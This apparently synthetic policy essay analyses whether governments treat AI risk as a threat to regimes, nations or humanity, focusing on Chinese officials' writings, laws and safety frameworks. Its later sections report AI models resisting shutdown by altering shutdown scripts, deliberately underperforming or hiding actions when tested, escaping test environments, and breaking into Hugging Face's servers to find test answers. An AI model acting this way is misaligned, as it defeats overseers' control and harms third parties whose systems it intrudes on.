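# Regime survival, national survival and human survival as objects of shared concern about AI risk

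## Species, state and regime as three meanings of survival

Governments now describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to survival, as well as a more familiar danger to jobs, privacy and elections. Some prominent AI researchers fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and that humanity might not survive. Officials share some of that fear, but they also worry that a hostile country might get the strongest systems first, that terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen, or that fabricated videos might turn a population against its rulers. When an official says that AI threatens "our" survival, this can therefore mean the survival of humanity, of one country, or of the people who currently govern that country.

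In most speeches about AI risk, nobody needs to say whether "survival" means that of the species, the state or the regime. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, told a conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary written in Beijing, says that scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely in response", but calls the consensus only apparent. Nodding did not commit them to anything, and we can tell whether they wanted to protect the same thing only when a measure against the danger requires some government to give something up.

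### Three objects of concern

An object of concern is the thing whose survival a government is trying to protect when it calls something a risk. Species survival means the continued existence of humanity, whoever governs it. National survival means the continued existence and independence of a particular state. Regime survival means the continued rule of a particular party, leader or system of government within a state.

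States have often survived the fall of their regimes. Iran's monarchy fell in 1979, but Iran kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. In East Germany, the ruling party lost power and then the state ceased to exist, all within about a year, but its people went on living in a larger Germany.

A regime is also more than its leader. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964, but the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. In a personal dictatorship, where one family controls the army, the courts and the treasury, the ruler's survival and the regime's may be nearly the same thing. In a democracy, a president who loses an election leaves office and the constitution stays in force. A leader may therefore favour a policy that helps the system but hurts his own career, or the reverse, so it matters whether a piece of evidence is about the regime or the leader. Chinese officials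 have an established term for the regime's survival, "political security", by which they mean the security of Communist Party leadership and the socialist system.

### Referent objects and regime security

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to the existence of something valuable, and an audience accepts both the claim and the emergency measures that come with it. They called this process securitization and the valuable thing the "referent object". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes their definition of referent objects as things "seen to be existentially threatened" that have "a legitimate claim to survival". The referent object is often the state, but in the political sphere it can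 be sovereignty, the form of government or the dominant ideology, so the framework could include regimes from the start. In *Securitisation Theory*, Eroukhmanoff (2018) draws from it the question "Security for whom?", which anyone can ask of an official text.

The phrase about legitimacy explains why the question is often hard to answer. If a ruling group openly asked the public to accept hardship so that it could stay in office, few people would agree. It therefore has good reason to describe threats to itself as threats to the nation, and it may sincerely believe that they are.

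Two scholars of the newer and poorer states put regimes at the centre of their accounts of security. Ayoob (1991), in *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, argued that the usual Western idea of security as protection from attack by other states fitted badly in countries where much of the danger to a government came from inside its borders. He instead tied security to weaknesses that could bring down a state's territory or institutions, or "the regimes that preside over these structures and profess to represent them internationally". Under his definition, debt and even famine count as security problems only if they threaten a state's boundaries, its institutions or the survival of its governing elite. Job (1992), in *The Insecurity Dilemma*, named the resulting conflict, in which the authorities define national security as the security of their own regime and so set it against the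 demands of ethnic, social and religious groups among their own people.

Ayoob attributed the pattern to a lack of time. European rulers had centuries to build states that their populations accepted, while postcolonial leaders had three or four decades. This explanation does not apply to the United States or present-day China, since neither is a weak new state. His definition applies more widely, and it raises the question of when rulers treat a danger as a matter of security. For an AI accident, as for a famine, the answer might be only when it endangers the rulers themselves.

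Humanity fits less easily into this literature. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" was an unclear term with no tradition of practice behind it. He later took the larger scale more seriously, and in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) examined security claims made above the level of states. They recalled that their school had paid such claims little attention because states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, and because audiences for claims about the whole international system are hard to find.

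Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in 2023, thought that policy had to overcome that difficulty. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humanity. His doctoral dissertation asked why states keep failing to adopt one. Its abstract, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts "humanity securitization" with "national securitization" in three cases: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears found that the great powers fail to act for humanity when they fear "the Other" more than the existential threat.

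His two-term contrast needs a third term, the regime. He includes the interests of powerful domestic groups among the conditions that push leaders towards the national story, but he does not treat the regime as an object of protection in its own right. His contrast would therefore put a government that refuses to restrict AI because it fears a foreign rival in the same category as one that refuses because it fears its own citizens.

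### Why opposing extinction shows so little

Human extinction would end every state and every regime, but a regime can fall while its people live on, usually in the same country. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes the same point about nuclear weapons and the state. Protecting humanity and protecting the nation are different aims, but failing to protect humanity also means failing to protect the nation.

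A ruler who cares only about staying in power therefore has good reason to oppose extinction, and so does a nationalist who is indifferent to foreigners. Almost any government would sincerely say that it does not want AI to kill everyone. That statement is about equally likely whether the government cares about the survival of its regime, its nation or humanity, so it is little evidence of which one it cares about. The useful evidence comes from cases where avoiding extinction requires a government to give up something else it wants.

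### An example with invented numbers

Suppose governments are negotiating a limit on AI, meaning a commitment to forgo or restrict some capability, use or practice, rather than an agreement to talk. This limit would reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction from 2% to 1%. It would also raise the chance that one of the negotiating regimes falls, if humanity survives, from 3% to 5%. Perhaps its police would lose a surveillance tool, or slower economic growth would weaken the ruling party's claim to competence. These figures are invented.

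The regime can end because humanity dies out, or it can fall while humanity survives. If *e* is the risk of extinction and *r* is the risk that the regime falls given that humanity survives, the total risk to the regime is *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

- Without the limit: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494, or 4.94%.
- With the limit: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, or 5.95%.

A government that cares only about its own rule refuses the limit because it makes losing power about one percentage point more likely. A government that cares only about the species accepts it because it lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. The two can vote differently even if they agree on every number and on how terrible extinction would be.

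The limit leaves the regime's total risk unchanged when 0.01 + 0.99 × *r* = 0.0494, so the break-even value of *r* is 0.0394 / 0.99, or about 3.98%. Below that figure, the self-interested regime signs as readily as the species-minded one, so observers can't infer its motives from its signature. Roughly speaking, the self-interested regime will accept just under one extra point of risk to its rule for each point of extinction risk that the limit removes.

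Real governments presumably care about more than one thing. Suppose a government counts the loss of its rule as 1 and the loss of humanity as an additional *w*. The limit then reduces its expected loss by 0.01 × *w* and adds 0.0101, so the government accepts whenever *w* is greater than about 1.01. On these numbers a refusal would be damning, because only a government that valued all of humanity at about the same as its own tenure, or less, would turn the offer down.

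That conclusion depends on the government believing the numbers. Suppose it thinks the risk of extinction is a hundred times smaller, so that the limit cuts it from 0.02% to 0.01%, while the figures for the government's own fall stay at 3% and 5%. The threshold for *w* rises to about 199, so a government could value humanity at a hundred times its own rule and still refuse. An observer therefore cannot tell from a refusal alone whether officials care too little about the species or doubt the danger. What officials have said about the size of the risk, preferably to each other and before the negotiation began, becomes important evidence.

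National survival complicates matters in a similar way. If 3% and 5% instead stand for the chance that the country loses its independence, for example because a rival cheats on the agreement, the arithmetic is the same. To tell whether a government refused in order to protect the country or itself, an observer has to look at what kind of limit it turned down.

### Four AI risks and what they endanger

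The table relates four commonly discussed AI risks to human, national and regime survival. "Uncontrolled AI" refers to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and each has possible exceptions.

| AI risk | Species survival | National survival | Regime survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI | Direct threat in the worst case | Direct threat, including to states that did not build the system | Direct threat; milder failures could also embarrass or disobey the rulers |
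| AI-made pandemics | Threat in the worst case, though most pandemics would leave humanity alive | Threat if deaths and disorder break the state's institutions | Threat, mostly through public anger at a failed response |
| A rival's decisive lead in AI | No direct threat, but a race to prevent it may make the first two risks worse | The most direct threat | Depends on whether the rival wants a different government or only a weaker competitor |
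| AI-spread dissent | None | Usually none, unless the dissent is separatist | The most direct threat |

Governments differ most on the lower half of the table. US President Donald Trump expressed the concern in the third row in July 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). The fourth row is close to the top concern of China's security minister. His September 2026 essay on AI put damage to social stability at the top and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

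A prediction follows from the table and the arithmetic together. If governments are mainly protecting their states and regimes, they would agree most easily on dangers that threaten everybody and that nobody in power wants to exploit, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus. They would not restrict capabilities that give them an advantage over a rival state unless they could verify that the rival had given them up too. Regimes that fear their own populations would reject any limit on AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, even if they express concern for humanity. They may also call for international rules against the fourth row of the table, and describe dissent as a shared danger.

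Evidence against the prediction would be a government that believes the risk of extinction is substantial and, to reduce it, accepts a limit that weakens its hold on power or its position against a rival. Agreement on pandemics would not count either way, since all three motives favor it. Weapons treaties, cybersecurity talks and the disarmament of small states are possible sources of evidence, because in each case governments had to decide what to give up.

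### Reading motives from words and conduct

Observers can't see a government's motives directly, so they infer them from what it lists first, what it pays for and what it refuses, some of which are much better evidence than others.

Lists are the weakest evidence of the three. The order of dangers in a speech reveals something about priorities, but it also reflects the author's job and the audience's expectations. A security minister, for example, will write about security. An omission is even weaker evidence, since a short essay leaves out most things. Wæver warned more generally in 1995 that those in power can always call something a security problem to gain control over it, and can use the label for their own purposes. The Inquirer commentary of 2025 raised much the same suspicion about AI. It argued that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models made American companies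 essential partners in controlling them, that European talk of ethics extended Europe's expertise in regulation, and that China's description of AI safety as a global public good supported its argument that a few nations should not monopolise the rules.

Language about humanity needs particular care in China's case because it did not begin with AI. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori (2024) studies Chinese security speech about humanity, civilization and nature in debates that include the Cold War, nuclear weapons and climate change. A Chinese text that names humanity as the thing at risk may express a new fear or follow an old diplomatic habit. A new fear is more likely if the text also describes how AI might cause the harm, since diplomatic habit does not require that explanation.

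Spending is better evidence, because money that goes to one purpose is not available for another. But one budget line can serve several purposes. Research into making AI systems obey instructions reduces the risk of losing control of them, and it also helps a censor who wants a chatbot to stay silent about a massacre. Such spending is therefore informative only if we know which failures the researchers are testing for.

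Refusals are the best available evidence of what a government will not trade. But a refusal can also come from doubt about the danger, or from a reasonable belief that the other side would cheat. An acceptance is weak evidence when a government renounces a capability it never had or never wanted, because it gives up nothing. Similarly, in the joint statements on AI that the United States and China made in 2026, a shared description of the risk is weaker evidence than any commitment to forgo something.

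No government has a single view, though the discussion so far has treated each as if it did. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) provides evidence from the United States. The study collected 25 texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, marked passages with thirty codes, and counted how often codes such as "security", "risk" and "adversary" appeared and which appeared together. The government texts differed. Some named an adversary and called for urgent measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk and regulation, with national security as the thing to protect. A 2024 State Department statement named no threat and nothing in need of protection. The technical organisations, by contrast, tended to speak of a danger to humanity as a whole.

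The two researchers attribute the differences among government texts partly to the mandates and structure of the departments that wrote them. Their sample is small and hand-picked, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each style is, but it does show that someone who read only one department's output would get the American position wrong. The same must be true in Beijing, where a security ministry, a science ministry and a party journal write for different readers, though outsiders see much less of the argument between them.

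For that reason, a sentence such as "China fears" or "Washington wants" is accurate only as shorthand for the view of a named office or leader at a particular date. Even a signed agreement may not reflect a single motive. One faction may have backed it out of concern for humanity, another because it constrained a rival, and a third because it thought the text too vague to matter.

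## China's security minister on AI and Communist Party rule

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that regulates online content and AI services. The essay named six risks from AI and put the threat to the political system first. Chen's ministry oversees China's intelligence services and secret police and reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

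Some foreign commentators took the essay as a sign of what Beijing really fears. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) contrasted the American AI executives who were then calling for slower development with a Communist Party worried mostly about its grip on politics. If that is right, Chinese officials' talk of protecting humanity is little guide to what they would give up to protect it. The essay is good evidence that the security ministry puts the regime first, but much weaker evidence that Beijing does not care about the other dangers.

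### The six risks

The financial news site JRJ reprinted Chen's list in Chinese, in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). It runs in this order:

1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to turn people against one another. Chen wrote that this directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.
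2. Cyberattack. AI is making it faster and easier to find software flaws and combine them into attacks, which endangers China's critical information infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.
3. Espionage and data leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users add to the losses when they feed sensitive material to foreign AI products.
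4. Foreign technology controls. Certain countries use blacklists, export restrictions and closed-source systems to keep advanced technology from others. Chen presented this as a danger to those countries' capacity to innovate and to the balanced growth of the global industry.
5. Algorithms in social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, and automated decisions leave it unclear who is responsible. Here the danger is to public order and to the state's ability to regulate, because the law keeps falling behind.
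6. Military use. The side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in war. Chen cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He did not say who was in danger, but the implied victim is a country whose army falls behind.

Only the item on political security is plainly about the regime. Any government of China, including an elected one, would worry about cyberattacks, spies and a stronger foreign army, so those items concern national survival. The complaint about technology controls is that China and others have too little access to AI. The item on social governance concerns both citizens and the regime, since a biased algorithm harms citizens first and becomes the Party's problem when they get angry.

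Chen's list of risks includes neither loss of control nor human extinction. The Chinese text does not contain *shikong*, the usual word for loss of control. Chen came closest when he discussed opaque algorithms, but there he worried about assigning blame for a bad decision and did not suggest that a machine might resist correction. Most of his risks involve a human opponent who uses AI against China, whereas loss of control doesn't require one.

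Halter notes that Chen borrowed language from a speech President Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July, in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Chen's essay may well include a stock phrase about human control elsewhere, but he did not list the loss of that control among his six dangers.

### Why political security comes first

Chen took this ranking from Xi's doctrine on national security. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he told readers to "unwaveringly implement a holistic approach to national security". Xi introduced the doctrine in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Central National Security Commission. It is "holistic" because it extends security to many fields, including territory, the economy, culture, technology and ecology. It also ranks them, with the security of the people as the purpose, political security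 as the root, economic security as the foundation, and military, cultural and social security as safeguards.

Article 3 of the 2015 National Security Law repeats this formula. Article 2 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to a list of things, starting with *guojia zhengquan*. This term is usually translated as "state power" and means the governing authority of the existing political order. Sovereignty, territorial integrity and the welfare of the people come after it.

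In the Party's theory, its leadership is the root because it makes every other kind of security possible. Party writers often cite the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party lost power in August 1991 and the state had broken up by the end of December. On this view, a minister who protects the Party is protecting the nation, so Chen would probably deny that he had to choose between them. The theory is open to doubt, since Taiwan's Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 after half a century in power, and the government it had built carried on under its opponents.

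The doctrine puts political security first, so a security official writing about food supply or outer space would probably start there too. A 2026 report by the business outlet Caixin, *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, also tied the essay to the national security reforms in China's latest five-year plan. The position of political security in Chen's list is therefore weak evidence of how he compares one AI danger with another. It reflects a ranking that the Party adopted in 2014, years before capable chatbots existed.

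Chen blamed the political danger on hostile forces, and any government would worry about foreign propaganda. Two Chinese scholars, Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, have described a broader problem. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, they divided the risk that AI poses to political security into three parts: conflicts over sovereignty in cyberspace, the drift of some users away from mainstream ideology, and weaker public identification with the political system. They recommended that human gatekeepers exercise firmer control over the algorithms that choose what people see. On their account, AI could damage political security without any hostile actor, for example if a recommendation system gives people what they like and this makes them care less for the Party.

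### The same priority in law

China has also written political security into binding rules for AI companies. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Chinese term for state power is again *guojia zhengquan*. Bans on separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography come later in the same sentence.

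Chinese courts have read "subversion" broadly. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for inciting subversion of state power, citing several essays and a petition for constitutional democracy. A company that wants its chatbot to comply with Article 4 therefore has to watch for peaceful arguments for a different political system as well as calls to riot.

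The scope of the measures also suggests that they are aimed more at political speech than at loss of control over AI. Providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The measures do not apply to companies and laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption fits a rule about political speech, because an unreleased model cannot persuade the public of anything. But a model that might escape its developers' control would be dangerous even inside the laboratory, so there would be little reason to exempt it from a rule meant to prevent loss of control. The exemption also reduces the burden on Chinese developers, which was presumably part of its purpose.

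China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a February 2024 technical document, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, each provider should keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted set has to cover China's political system, its history and its heroes and martyrs, so a developer has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse every political question.

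The same document advises providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test questions or pass mark for any of these.

Since then, China has added to the rules it set in the 2023 measures. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (邹, 2026) reviews the rules in force this autumn. He explains that a revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, which supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision. The revision raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators whose security failures have especially grave consequences, and to 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. Martin reports that public AI services still have to undergo a government security review and register before launch.

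Much of this law protects ordinary people. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which anyone who creates and uses a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent violates that person's rights. Zou gives fraud with cloned faces and voices as a main reason for regulation. He also points out that more than 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in elections and political communication, so China is not alone in protecting its politics from fabricated media. But the American election laws protect contests that incumbents can lose, while Article 4 protects a system in which the Communist Party cannot be voted out.

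Chinese law requires companies to satisfy the government about political content before they launch a chatbot. The CAC's updated AI governance framework, published the day after Chen's essay, names loss of control as a core risk, but it is guidance, not law. This legal difference is stronger evidence of the government's priorities than the order of Chen's essay, because companies must spend money to comply and the state accepts slower launches.

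Part of the reason China regulates chatbots' political content more strictly than the risk of losing control of AI may be that it knows how. Chinese officials had censored the internet for two decades before chatbots arrived, and an examiner can judge a chatbot's answer about the Tiananmen massacre in seconds. No government has an equally reliable test of whether a model would resist correction.

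### What other Chinese officials have listed

Twelve days before Chen's essay, a CAC official named Wang Lihong gave reporters a different list of AI risks. 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports five: technical weaknesses that make AI output unreliable; leaps in capability, accompanied by an emerging extreme risk of loss of control; fast-changing applications; misuse that disturbs social order and ethics; and technological hegemony. The list does not name political security.

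The CAC published Chen's essay and is China's main internet censor. Wang did not start with political content, as she should have if officials simply listed their own responsibilities first. This may be because she was speaking to the press ahead of a public cybersecurity week. But her list is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials regard loss of control as a foreign preoccupation.

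Xi has spoken in similar terms. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), quotes him as saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI must always remain under human control and that safeguards against losing control must keep up. Xi outranks Chen, so his words count for more as a statement of policy, but he was addressing an international audience, to whom talk of political security would have appealed less.

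Writers for domestic readers have also taken up the theme. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, published in the Party's main newspaper on 1 December, 张 (2026) listed loss of control of AI systems among the risks and proposed special monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. Zhang Hongshi (张) runs a regional academy of social sciences. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (2025) used the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident" to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. Weng Chunlu (翁) was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Neither makes policy, but people inside Party institutions can evidently write about AI catastrophe, and in November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried an essay that raised a threat to human survival.

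"Control" is an ambiguous term, however, and "human control" does not specify which humans. In 2014 Chinese regulators used the phrase "secure and controllable" for banking technology that did not depend on foreign suppliers. Zhang's article uses the same phrase for a programme that includes privacy, reliable models and tracing the origin of content. To a censor, a chatbot that users can persuade to mock the Party is already out of control.

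Chen's reference to humanity is weak evidence of concern for the survival of the species. In Cowhig's translation, he wrote that "we must consider the well-being of all humanity", and then turned to livelihoods, education and healthcare. He also called AI an international public good that should help poorer countries catch up. These claims are about who should benefit from AI, and they don't depend on a risk of extinction. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which 网信中国's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) reproduces, also makes the common well-being of humanity a goal. It then opposes the use of AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' "social systems", so it combines concern for humanity with the protection of regimes, with no apparent conflict between them.

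We can't infer from Chen's list whether China's leaders privately fear losing control of AI. His ministry deals with rumours, hackers and spies, so he would probably have written about them either way.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presents Chen's essay as part of a refusal to slow down, and the text supports this reading. Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition, wanted China to seize the opportunity, and treated innovation as the driving force and security as a baseline. As background to the political danger, he wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June.

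Chen wanted to press ahead with AI. A government that cared only about staying in power might have found slower development attractive, since fewer and weaker models would generate fewer rumours. His most likely reason was a fear that China would fall behind foreign rivals, which is a concern about the nation. But the Party also depends on economic growth for its popularity, so some of his enthusiasm may have been for the regime's sake.

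## Chinese official warnings that AI could threaten human survival

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide, warned of human extinction from AI. It appeared in that year's 22nd issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and went online on 16 November, two months after Chen Yixin left extinction off his list of AI risks. The journal gave no post or institution for Qing Yuan, and the name is probably a pseudonym.

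Qing Yuan's warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing wrote that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even gravely endanger human survival.

An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Qing Yuan may have meant something looser. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, as a "burst" of intelligence. The translation matters little, because Qing Yuan had already described advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves, in ways that ordinary tests cannot predict.

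The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph about cross-border risks. Qing Yuan had just described faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan presented the danger to survival as even more alarming and concluded that no country could contain such risks alone.

Qing Yuan went beyond the usual diplomatic language about humanity and described how the harm might happen. AI could improve itself faster than evaluators can follow, and its goals could drift away from what people intended. Researchers who fear extinction make much the same argument. Qing Yuan gave no probability or date.

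### Red lines without a slowdown

Qing Yuan said governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment and make full use of AI's economic value, while drawing safety red lines that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan did not specify the red lines or ask anyone to slow down.

In the essay, Qing Yuan complained that technology keeps developing faster than the rules for it, and proposed speeding up regulation by developing and sharing tools that find software flaws, detect deepfakes and assess risks. Qing Yuan also said governments should build a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

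Qing Yuan proposed that hostile powers start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Small projects would build the trust needed for a comprehensive agreement. Autonomous weapons would be a subject for long-term dialogue.

This route is slow for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon. A shared flood-warning system does not make a frontier model easier to control, and Qing Yuan complained in the same essay that talks on a single technical standard can take years. Starting with disaster relief may still be sensible, since governments that can't cooperate on flood warnings are unlikely to let each other inspect their AI laboratories. But cooperation on disaster relief requires China to give up almost nothing, so the proposal is little evidence of what its leaders would sacrifice to prevent extinction.

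Qing Yuan also called on countries to oppose the overuse of "national security" in AI and the practice of placing one's own security above that of others. In context, this is aimed at the United States, because the essay attacks unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs that shut out poorer countries, though as worded the principle would apply to every government, including China's. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and lifting the restrictions would help Chinese companies catch up. The concrete concession sought in the essay would therefore come from the United States.

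### Loss of control in the official frameworks

The government had been moving towards this warning for two years. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the CAC. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

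In September 2025 the committee made this scenario more specific. AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and only then gather resources and copy itself. The committee also added a principle of trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development. The connection between loss of control and human survival thus appeared on a government website before it appeared in *Qiushi*.

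TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, focuses more than earlier versions did on what existing systems have reportedly done, and less on what future ones might do. The committee described models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. It also described models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and others that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems. The committee concluded that such behaviour could defeat safety restrictions and let AI evade human intervention.

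The preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development would exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is close to the intelligence explosion that Qing Yuan described two months later in more vivid language.

TC260 also called for timely action on dangers to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. It listed human survival separately from national security. The list does not mention political security, though Party doctrine counts that as part of national security.

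In the framework, however, the committee also called the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It promised companies room to make and correct mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, where they can try new products under supervision. On catastrophic risks, it promised to study guidelines that countries could agree on. It also listed export controls by "individual countries" among the dangers to AI's supply chain.

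State media gave the loss-of-control passages little attention. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster CNR, quoted officials and industry experts on testing, compliance and companies' duties but did not mention loss of control. A short explainer leaves out most of a long document, but this one suggests that officials were mainly preparing companies for more paperwork and inspections.

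### Xi's July speech and the Hugging Face break-in

Between the second and third versions, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on the speech, lists three more of his questions, about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, rules that lag behind technology, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Xi said AI should be a trusted tool for humanity.

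Xi's main passage on risk, translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". Officials and Party writers have reused it almost word for word, including in Framework 3.0's principle on loss of control and in Qing Yuan's essay. A Chinese author who calls for human control of AI may therefore only be repeating Xi. But Qing Yuan went further than Xi's passage, which did not mention human survival.

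A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?", 2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on an incident at the American company OpenAI. Zhong Yan explained that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers relaxed some safeguards but did not allow direct access to the internet. The models got around this restriction, worked out that the platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong Yan compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

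Zhong Yan's commentary retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into a heap of them without any malice. Zhong Yan also argued that checking each thing an AI says does not make the AI safe, because it can combine thousands of small steps into a course of action that its designers never imagined. The commentary cited both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. It sided with those who think the risk is real.

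Zhong Yan then blamed American policy for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety, and argued that the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation. The commentary said leading AI companies should develop their models prudently and fit them with guardrails, but it ruled out refusing to develop AI. The piece is evidently both a sincere account of how an AI might slip out of control and an attack on a rival.

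### Alarm about the species or an argument with Washington

jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the November essay in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if the leadership thought the idea foolish.

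But not everything *Qiushi* publishes is policy. In April it ran an essay by security minister Chen Yixin on the threats facing China. According to a summary by the research firm Trivium China (2026), he listed six kinds, starting with foreign-backed subversion, and did not include loss of control over AI. The journal can evidently publish one set of concerns in spring and a different set in autumn. As jacquesthibs acknowledges, some readers may take Qing Yuan's warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

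More senior people have also shown signs of concern. In ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang points to talk of AI guardrails at Xi's summit with Donald Trump in May, a planning official's promise in June to strengthen prevention and explore joint oversight of AI, and Xi's decision to attend the Shanghai conference for the first time. She reads the language of prevention as an instruction to regulators to suppress risks before they spread.

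Her colleague Jordan Schneider, who founded the publication, is more sceptical of Xi's July speech. He suggests it "could just be a barbarian handling exercise", meaning a performance for foreigners. In 2017 Xi told the World Economic Forum that China would defend open trade, but Beijing later used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia during security disputes. The timing of Qing Yuan's essay also fits Schneider's suspicion. It went online four months after he wrote, and three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

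Warning about extinction helps China in its arguments with Washington. It makes China look responsible while Trump is dismissing constraints on AI, and it makes export controls look petty beside a danger all countries share. China also gives up nothing by issuing the warning if no one has to stop building AI.

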